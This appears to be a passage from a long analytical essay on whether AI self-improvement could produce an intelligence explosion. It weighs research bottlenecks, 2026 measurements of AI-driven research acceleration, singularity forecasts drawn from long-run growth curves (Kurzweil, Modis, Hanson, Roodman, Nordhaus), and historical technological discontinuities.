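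- If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of computers puts a cap on research effort however many AI researchers there are, and *d* eventually falls to φ − 1.

With the purely illustrative values φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, *d* is 0.2 in the first case, −0.15 in the second and −0.5 in the third. Because ideas are equally hard to find in all three cases, the change from an explosion to a slowdown is due only to the shortage of computing power.

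A shortage of time could do the same. If a training run takes three weeks, a thousand AI researchers waiting for the result will not make it finish sooner. They can choose the next run more carefully or try the idea first on a smaller model, but they still eventually need the result. Waiting slows software research less than drug development, where a trial must wait for human bodies to respond, which is one reason forecasters expect an explosion to begin with software.

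Tasks that only humans can do also limit how much AI can speed up research. If people must do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than ten times faster, even if the other nine tenths take no time. The limit disappears only if people's share of the work keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a model with two separate effects. A 1% rise in the level of technology increases the amount of AI research per unit of computing power by one percentage and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by another. The model leaves out computing bottlenecks, so it cannot show on its own that an explosion would happen.

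Because of these limits, *d* probably won't stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the training process that are easy to test, and further progress then depends on the other parts. If a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free without improving the other, the total cost falls by nearly half and then stops falling. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

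### Estimates of the returns to research

If AI did all the research and labour could freely replace computing power, *d* would be positive whenever doubling research effort more than doubled the level of software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that past estimates from several fields of software generally meet this condition, but it puts the chance of an accelerating feedback loop at only "roughly even". Whitfill and Wu are a little more guarded about the same literature, finding the evidence for a positive *d* "imperfect and mixed".

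Cunningham and colleagues collected figures that allow a rough check. They show that, when growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency include threefold for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, and tenfold for the whole process. As for research effort, staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these multiples, a threefold gain in efficiency and a 3.3-fold rise in effort give a return of 0.9, just short of the threshold of 1 for an explosion. A tenfold gain and a twofold rise give 3.3, well above the threshold.

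These past returns may also overstate what AI researchers could achieve with the machines they already had. By one estimate, pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest systems but only 1.5-fold in small ones. This suggests that part of the benefit of new algorithms appears only when developers use ever more computing power.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' use of computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If a company can easily replace researchers with computers, it should do so when researchers become relatively more expensive. In this simple model σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computing power and labour were good substitutes.

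Larger systems may require larger experiments, so they then re-estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. The estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In other checks, the first model gave values from 0.9 to 2.8, and the second gave values near or below zero.

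Neither answer deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent one third as much on it as on training. If the true fraction was different but constant, the error would not affect the results, but if it changed over time, both results could be distorted. They warn that the assumption could make the second result "badly wrong", because it fixes the number of frontier experiments from the start. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

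A value of σ between these extremes might be the most interesting, because a bottleneck could then take a long time to appear. Suppose computing power and labour each account for half of research spending, and computing power stays fixed. Unlimited labour can then at most double research effort if σ = 0.5, but can raise it up to sixteenfold if σ = 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark scores. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports, they estimated that each point had actually raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. On these estimates, the loop was too weak in September 2026 to sustain an acceleration,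 though they thought it was getting stronger and might soon be strong enough.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Even companies with all the data find this hard to measure. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, they estimated that AI made them four times faster on average, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes testing such claims by asking whether the company would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour. Redwood, an AI safety group, thought it very unlikely that the company would be. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had found a staff survey to be poor evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's general difficulty in judging their own speed.

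Experiments, by contrast, can understate how much AI speeds up work. METR (2026) began a trial in August 2025 that compared software developers working with and without AI. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who gain most from AI were presumably the least willing to give it up, so the measured speed-up of between 4% and 20% was probably too low.

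Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times the code would yield √8, or about 2.8, times as much research under a standard economic model. This assumes that the new lines are as useful as the old ones, and others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Faster coding may allow people to try more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

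The most informative study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

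METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so outsiders must take a good deal on trust. They already had a reason to be careful, because in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while figures in the private version implied 1.97 on one leading indicator, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

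In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project used METR's finding to estimate the feedback alone, putting the speed-up caused by AI at 1.7 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the old pace of 1 gives this figure. The same calculation gives about 1.3 if one starts from the 1.4 that includes other companies, and 1.1 from the bottom of METR's range.

A figure of 1.7 would still be large, because it refers to the pace of progress as a whole, and the supply of computing power does not grow faster just because staff work faster. If labour has half the weight in research effort, employees would need to be nearly three times as productive to produce it. In the most aggressive version of the group's own model, less than three months old, the probability of such a speed-up was below 4%. The group moved its forecasts sharply earlier in response. A year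 before, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it had moved them several years later, largely because it then expected smaller speed-ups from AI. Forecasts of an explosion evidently depend heavily on this one uncertain number.

### A faster pace and a stronger loop

Research can speed up without an intelligence explosion. In the equation, better tools might raise *c*, the pace at a given level of software, and leave *d* unchanged. Most technologies that help researchers have done only this. To show that *d* is positive, researchers would have to hold the stock of computers fixed and find that the speed-up kept growing as the software improved. Nobody has run that experiment, because the companies keep buying computers.

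A rising speed-up is not decisive either. Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which the speed-up from AI grows from 1.2 times in May 2026 to 1.7 times by November. A strong feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would a company handing over coding to AI, then testing, then the analysis of results. Each step speeds up research, and the process ends when there is nothing left to hand over.

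AI progress has also accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, finds that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers started to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of that one, but another such development could explain it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

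Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model came up earlier, assesses each link in the chain separately in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He considers the finding strong evidence that better AI supplies more research labour, but weaker evidence that more labour brings more research effort. A doubled pace rules out the view that labour achieves almost nothing without more computers, but a shortage of them could still appear later, as in the case of σ = 0.8. Davidson became only slightly more confident about the last link, from effort to better AI. Overall, he thinks an explosion is now more likely but "far from inevitable".

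The second of the four premises has the best support. AI already helps to design better AI, and METR's evidence suggests that it makes a measurable difference at one leading company. The first premise is well supported for coding and other checkable work, but it is still an extrapolation for the judgement that directs research. The third is also an extrapolation. The published estimates allow *d* to be positive or negative, and the only attempt to measure the complete loop found it slightly too weak to sustain acceleration. There is now evidence of acceleration, but not of acceleration that sustains itself, so Thorstad's objection is weaker but still unanswered. The fourth premise is almost untested because the process has not yet gone far enough to meet a physical limit or a serious decision to stop.

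A negative *d* would be only partly reassuring. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times faster even without self-reinforcing feedback, and doubts that people could handle that pace.

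## Reading a singularity off past growth

Some forecasters expect a singularity without looking inside AI companies. They plot the past growth of a quantity, such as computing power or world output, and extend the curve until it becomes impossibly steep. This argument is odd because it treats the continuation of a past trend as evidence that the future will be nothing like the past.

Steady change can lead to an abrupt one. Water over a steady flame warms by about the same amount each minute, and then it boils. Nobody could predict the boiling from the warming alone. Similarly, a forecaster has to know which law a quantity follows, because laws that lead to completely different outcomes can produce nearly the same curve for a long time.

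### Three curves that begin alike

Growth is exponential if a quantity *y* rises by the same percentage every year:

dy/dt = *s* × *y*

Here *s* is the growth rate. The doubling time never changes, and *y* is finite at every date, however large it gets.

Hyperbolic growth, whose rate rises with size, follows the feedback equation for AI research in different letters:

dy/dt = *s* × *y*^(1+*B*)

where *B* is greater than zero. If *y* becomes infinite at date *T*, the growth rate at any earlier time *t* is

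1/(*B* × (*T* − *t*))

With *B* = 1, for example, the quantity grows at 5% a year when twenty years remain and at 10% when ten remain.

Growth is S-shaped, or logistic, if it depends both on the size already reached and on the room left below a ceiling *M*:

dy/dt = *a* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*M*)

Rabbits in a fenced field multiply roughly like this. While *y* is small compared with *M*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly increase is largest when *y* is half of *M*, and after that the curve levels off.

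In the following table, all three quantities start at 1 and at first grow by 7% a year. The hyperbola has *B* = 0.1, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 16 | 27 | 15 |
| 60 | 67 | 232 | 41 |

After twenty years the highest figure is only 13% above the lowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. But the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 143, while the S-curve never passes 100.

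An exponential curve has no "knee" where it turns sharply upwards, although people who expect a singularity often say that we are near one. Moving ten years along the curve has the same effect as multiplying every value by a constant, so the apparent bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, draws one exponential at four different scales, and the apparent knee moves from year 70 to year 7.

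In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that on an exponential curve the singularity is always about to happen. If Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same curve in 1800, it would have seemed to shoot upwards then. Kelly's point doesn't apply to a hyperbola, because the date *T* is the same no matter who draws the graph or when. So it matters a great deal whether past growth has been exponential or faster than exponential.

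### Computing power and knowledge

Kurzweil tried to derive the answer from how technology develops. In More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he sets out a model with two quantities: *V*, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power:

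*V* = *C*₁ × *W*

dW/dt = *C*₂ × *V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = *C*₁ × *C*₂ × *W*, which is exponential growth.

In Kurzweil's data, computing power per dollar grew faster than exponentially, doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. He therefore added exponential growth in spending on computers, which multiplies the right-hand side by a factor such as e^(*rt*). The growth rate of *W* then also rises exponentially, making *W* a double exponential. (The formula Kurzweil printed for this case simplifies to an exponential of *t* squared, which grows more slowly than the solution to his equations.) Even a double exponential is finite at every date, so Kurzweil called this the conservative view.

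The roboticist Hans Moravec thought it too conservative. He argued that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If one discovery halves the computation a task needs and another doubles what a chip can do, together they give a fourfold gain. Computing power should then grow exponentially with knowledge, *V* = e^*W*. If knowledge still grows at a speed proportional to computing power, and we leave out the constants,

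dW/dt = e^*W*

Dividing by e^*W* and integrating gives e^(−*W*) = *T* − *t*, so

*V* = 1/(*T* − *t*)

Both computing power and knowledge become infinite at time *T*.

The two men agreed that this went too far, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce a singularity and found that the square root of *W* in the exponent was enough. Kurzweil noticed that his original assumption was enough if spending on computers also rose in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power would then grow as *W*², which would also reach infinity at a finite date.

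Moravec found the cases between *W* and *W*² hard to analyse, but for simple powers the feedback equation leads to a singularity whenever the exponent is above 1. If *W* starts at 1, the singularity occurs after 1 unit of time for *W*², 10 units for *W*^1.1 and 100 units for *W*^1.01.

Kurzweil concluded that whether the singularity is a wall or a surge depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He meant this as a reason to take the wall seriously, but it is also a good reason to distrust the method, because nobody can measure "world knowledge" well enough to tell a power of 1 from a power of 1.01. The equations also leave out everything that might slow the process, such as the cost of chip factories or the supply of electricity.

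### The milestones and who chose them

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a much broader claim. He argues that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, provides better tools for creating the next, so the process speeds up. To support this, he plots milestones in history, from the first cells to the computer, and shows that the gaps between them have shrunk at a regular rate.

Most of the fourteen lists of milestones came from Modis, who had collected them for two articles of his own and thought Kurzweil had made far too much of them. Modis had received one list without dates and supplied the dates himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, made after he had seen the other lists. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only one list, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period from the big bang to the present with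 its author's own dates. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others, and then described the evidence as coming from fifteen independent sources.

Deriving a rate of change from milestones raises a deeper problem. The lists in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) contain 302 events, which fall into 28 clusters. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are about equally important, the change each brings must be inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so shorter gaps mean faster change by definition. The acceleration is real only if the people who wrote the lists judged agriculture and the internet by the same standard of importance.

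Modis doubts that they did. People remember recent events better than remote ones. Someone once told him, for example, that Facebook belonged on the list because it was just as important as the internet. He concedes that this alone could explain the whole pattern. This is the best objection to the milestone argument, and it counts equally against Modis's use of the same data to predict a slowdown.

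The data at least yield predictions that we can now check. Modis fitted two curves to the change per milestone. In the one he calls exponential, each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the previous one. Gaps that shrink in this way add up to a finite total, so in calendar time the curve is a hyperbola. On this curve, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and the amount of change would become infinite soon after 2022. On the other curve, which is S-shaped, the next two milestones were due in 2033 and 2078.

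Some twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that he had seen none of the milestones that the exponential trend implied. But his own curve has not predicted them very well either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, which puts it at least eight years ahead of his earlier forecast. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. In a May 2026 paper, he still maintains that the milestones fit a bell-shaped curve of change and that the rise in technological novelty may soon start to slow. It is hard to see what could refute this, because he decides which inventions count and refits the curve after each one.

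John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", denied that progress was accelerating. In Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), *The Singularity*, he argues that progress affecting human life was faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. In 1815 soldiers fought the battle of New Orleans weeks after the war had ended, because the news had not reached them. By 1870 a telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic and a railway crossed North America. As a test, McCarthy proposed imagining a month without the inventions of each century, and he thought it would be much less stressful to give up those of the twentieth. This is one man's judgement too, but it shows that the trend can easily disappear when importance is judged by a different standard. McCarthy still expected human-level machines to revolutionise society, at a date nobody could name.

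### Every exponential ends, but where?

Modis's other main objection is that nothing real grows exponentially forever. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix by the historian Michael Bess, illustrates this with Kurzweil's own figures. Kurzweil held that the twentieth century's achievements would take only twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, and that the world would then repeat them in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. Bess continued the halving and found that after fifteen steps, or about 28 years, a century's worth of change would take roughly eight hours.

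Bess blames exponential growth for this result, but an exponential has a constant doubling time. Repeatedly halving the doubling time makes the sequence absurd, because it turns the curve into a hyperbola. The objection therefore doesn't rule out ordinary exponential growth, at least for a while. Bess is right that such growth must stop eventually, but it can have large effects first, as a nuclear chain reaction can destroy a city before the fuel runs out or the blast scatters it.

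The forecast therefore depends on how far away the ceiling is. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but says that a new technology takes over when an old one is exhausted, and that the whole series won't reach its limits until long after the singularity. Modis replies that a series of S-curves is usually part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. To estimate the ceiling, he looks at cases such as world population and American oil production, picks out the moment when each seemed to explode, and finds that the final ceiling was always less than 100 times the level at that moment. He infers that computing power can rise by less than a factor of 100 after 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

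This does not work, because Modis has just shown that the point where a curve seems to explode depends on the observer. For world population, he places it at about 1950 in one paragraph and in the mid-seventeenth century in the next. The early part of an S-curve also contains almost no information about its ceiling. Modis's fit to twentieth-century population levels off at 9 billion people, while his fit to the last two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. Growth surely ends, but we cannot infer from that whether it ends before or after machines overtake people.

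### World output as a series of growth modes

Economic output, unlike milestones, can be compared over time without judging how important inventions such as the steam engine were. But nobody recorded output for most of history, which is a serious disadvantage.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, made the first formal attempt to describe the whole record as a few periods of steady exponential growth. Robin Hanson, an economist, used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million years BC. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked them out from estimates of population. Hanson replaced the oldest ones with newer figures based on genetic evidence. His preferred model has three modes:

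| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson estimated that if another change of the same kind occurred, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, depending on which past change he used as the guide. His more plausible dates for the change fell between 2067 and 2120. Hanson expects a new break because the earlier breaks resembled one another, so his forecast of rupture assumes that a past pattern will continue.

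The model fitted the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, but it had eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola only three. Hanson also ran a fairer test, using only the data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. A simpler version of his model, which added four exponentials, came close with a prediction of 35-fold growth. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold growth.

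The preferred version has been no more accurate since. It implies that at the changeover in 2020 the world economy should have been growing at nearly 6% a year, the average of the farming and industrial rates, and still speeding up. Growth in 2026 is forecast to be 3.1%. Two or three past changes are also very few from which to predict the next mode, and Hanson had to include the growth of animal brains over 550 million years to get a third.

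### Roodman's hyperbola

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to the entire record. He was reviving an idea from 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula matched the estimates well and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a day they chose as a joke. That date has now passed, and the population growth rate has fallen by about half since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968.

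Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used economic output, which has not slowed as much. His series runs from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each and world output was $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. His model combines a hyperbola with random shocks, using mathematics that economists developed to price stock options, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything that follows. In some of his simulated histories the economy takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

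Randomness did not make the infinity avoidable, though Roodman had hoped it would. The technical version, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times larger tends to grow about 3.5 times as fast. Starting from 2019 output, the chance that the model never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for reaching it is 2047, give or take 16 years.

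Roodman reads the infinite output in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and that some factor missing from the model will eventually take over. He does not believe that output will actually become infinite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion.

He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles everything except technology, output doubles, because there are now two copies of the same economy. If technology doubles as well, each copy becomes twice as productive and output quadruples. Reinvesting four units instead of one then raises every input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36, so the growth rate keeps rising. Economists avoid this result in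 standard models only by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of spending on research.

For most of history, the extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. That link broke when richer families began to have fewer children, which probably best explains why growth stopped accelerating. AI could restore the link between output and ideas, because a company with more money can always run more AI researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion. But in that case the argument depends on the research loop again, and the long curve of past growth shows only that such loops have mattered before.

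The curve fits the recent past badly. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions when Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a break. Since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. With *B* = 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, the growth formula implies that the world economy should be growing by nearly 9% a year in 2026, about three times the actual forecast.

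One could keep the same *B* and use today's growth rate to calculate a new date. A rate of 3.1% puts infinity about sixty years away, in the 2080s. If growth is still 3.1% in 2036, the same calculation will put it in the 2090s. The hyperbola's date stays fixed only while growth keeps accelerating, and when growth is steady the date moves one year later every year, as Kelly said of exponentials.

### How much do we know about ancient growth?

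In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. The economist Michael Kremer had made the claim famous in 1993, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, all of Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also examined archaeological evidence, including radiocarbon dates, and most of it did not clearly show hyperbolic growth. He thinks a single change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

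Estimates of early growth rates are very sensitive to errors in the output figures. Suppose historians believe that output doubled between AD 1 and 1500, but their figure for AD 1 is too low by a factor of 1.5. Output then grew by only a third, and the yearly growth rate was less than half of what they thought. Errors of this size are quite likely. Similar results from several studies don't amount to independent confirmation, because the studies often share the same figures. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, for example, reports that growth has risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy, but it relies on the De Long series that Hanson used.

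In the discussion of the post, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were mostly unreliable, but denied that this helped Garfinkel's alternative. He argued that growth has accelerated fairly continuously since 1500, the period with the best data, and that a model with separate eras needs more adjustable numbers to fit the data equally well. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, when a singularity only requires *B* to be above zero. Roodman also agreed that growth may speed up in episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

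In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right. Growth is much faster than it was a thousand years ago, but we do not know whether it rose smoothly or in two or three jumps, and the two histories support different forecasts.

### Nordhaus's tests

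The economist William Nordhaus asked what we should already be seeing if a singularity were near. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, whether this happens depends on how easily "information capital", such as computers and software, can replace labour and other inputs. If it replaces them easily, the fast-growing part of the economy takes over the rest and growth rises without limit. If it does not, cheaper computing eventually stops raising growth, because people still need goods such as food that computing cannot replace.

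Nordhaus ran the model with a fixed labour force, capital that becomes 10% more productive every year, and fairly easy substitution. Growth became explosive after about seventy years. He then compared six consequences of the model with American data, most of it up to 2014 or 2015.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Elasticity of substitution close to 1 | Ambiguous |
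| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Its share has risen, mainly through intellectual property | Positive |
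| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No general acceleration there | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when they would reach the levels at which growth takes off in the model. Capital's share of income would reach its level in about 2100, give or take twenty years, and information's share of capital would do so more than a century from now. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

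These tests are more useful than another fitted curve, because anyone can repeat them as new figures come in. The dates are less convincing, because Nordhaus extended the trends in straight lines although his own model is about trends that bend upwards. The model also has nothing like Good's feedback loop. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. An economy could fail all six tests until the year AI began to improve itself quickly.

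### The figures for 2026

In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), Axios reported the government's revised estimate and attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment encouraged by the AI boom. The 4.3% is an annualized rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. Sustained growth of 4.3% a year would double the economy in 16 to 17 years, but it is less than a quarter of Nordhaus's threshold.

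The growth rate also includes the building of data centres, which counts as output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. Output per hour worked is a better guide to whether AI is raising productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), reports that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. That is a respectable rise, but it is at the low end of the range for the past two years and shows no sign of acceleration.

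These figures rule out the claim that the American economy has already entered a new growth regime. They are much weaker evidence about whether it is about to enter one, because all three curves look alike at the beginning, a fast-growing AI sector can stay too small to affect the total until late, and businesses take time to adopt new tools. A single quarter of strong or weak growth is not evidence for or against a change of regime.

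If world growth resumed its old acceleration from the present 3.1%, Roodman's value of *B* implies that output would double in about 19 years and that growth would by then have reached about 4.6%. Economists would need most of that time to distinguish such a slow rise from ordinary booms and recessions. A much faster acceleration would show in the output figures sooner, but anyone watching AI research directly would probably have noticed the change already.

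## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

World output combines thousands of products, so it can grow smoothly even when individual technologies jump ahead of their trends. If such jumps are common, a sudden advance in AI would have precedents, at least as a jump in level. AI Impacts spent several years looking for such jumps, and Grace (2020) reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

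### Sizing a jump in years

The group sizes a jump by the years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, gives an example. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. If the quantity grows by a steady percentage, the same method counts doublings:

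size of jump = (doublings since the last record × old doubling time) − time since the last record

AI Impacts classifies a jump of ten to a hundred years as moderate and anything bigger as large. Its method subtracts the time that has passed, so if a field stands still for a century and then catches up with its trend in a day, that doesn't count as a jump.

Arithmetic alone gives some implausible results. Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, probably in part because he was now heading for a place he knew, and *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (AI Impacts, 2019) counts this as 1,465 years of progress. According to AI Impacts' account of its methods (2019), a researcher therefore also judged whether each jump clearly left an established trend, and the group calls those that did "robust".

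Grace reports ten events that caused large robust jumps and five that caused moderate robust ones. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too noisy, short or sparse to be sure that something unusual had happened. Grace's text mentions 37 trends, but its closing summary and the project's main page give 38. The main page also lists 53 "smaller or less robust" events, which combine the five moderate robust cases with the 48 uncertain ones. It counts 88 jumps from 63 events because one event can set records on several measures.

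The ten events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats this figure as something like an upper bound for technology in general. Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

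### Three jumps

Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in June 1919. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the record for a liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Aeroplanes themselves had improved more gradually. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed for a liner in 1909. Growth of about 9% a year would have taken planes from that speed to the 122 miles an hour of the 1919 flight. (This compares a top speed with an average, so real growth was probably somewhat faster.) But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles, so planes could not affect the record while they were gaining speed. The record jumped in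 1919 because planes could finally fly far enough, and it then reflected sixteen years of improvement at once.

The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, showed the same threshold effect. A missile that coasts most of the way needs a speed of very roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to beat aircraft by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone who had followed rockets separately could have predicted the jump.

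Nuclear weapons are harder to explain by steady progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful, another eleven doublings. At the earlier rate of 500 years per doubling, that is more than 5,500 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. It attributes the jump to nuclear reactions releasing vastly more energy than chemical ones. By 1960, the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

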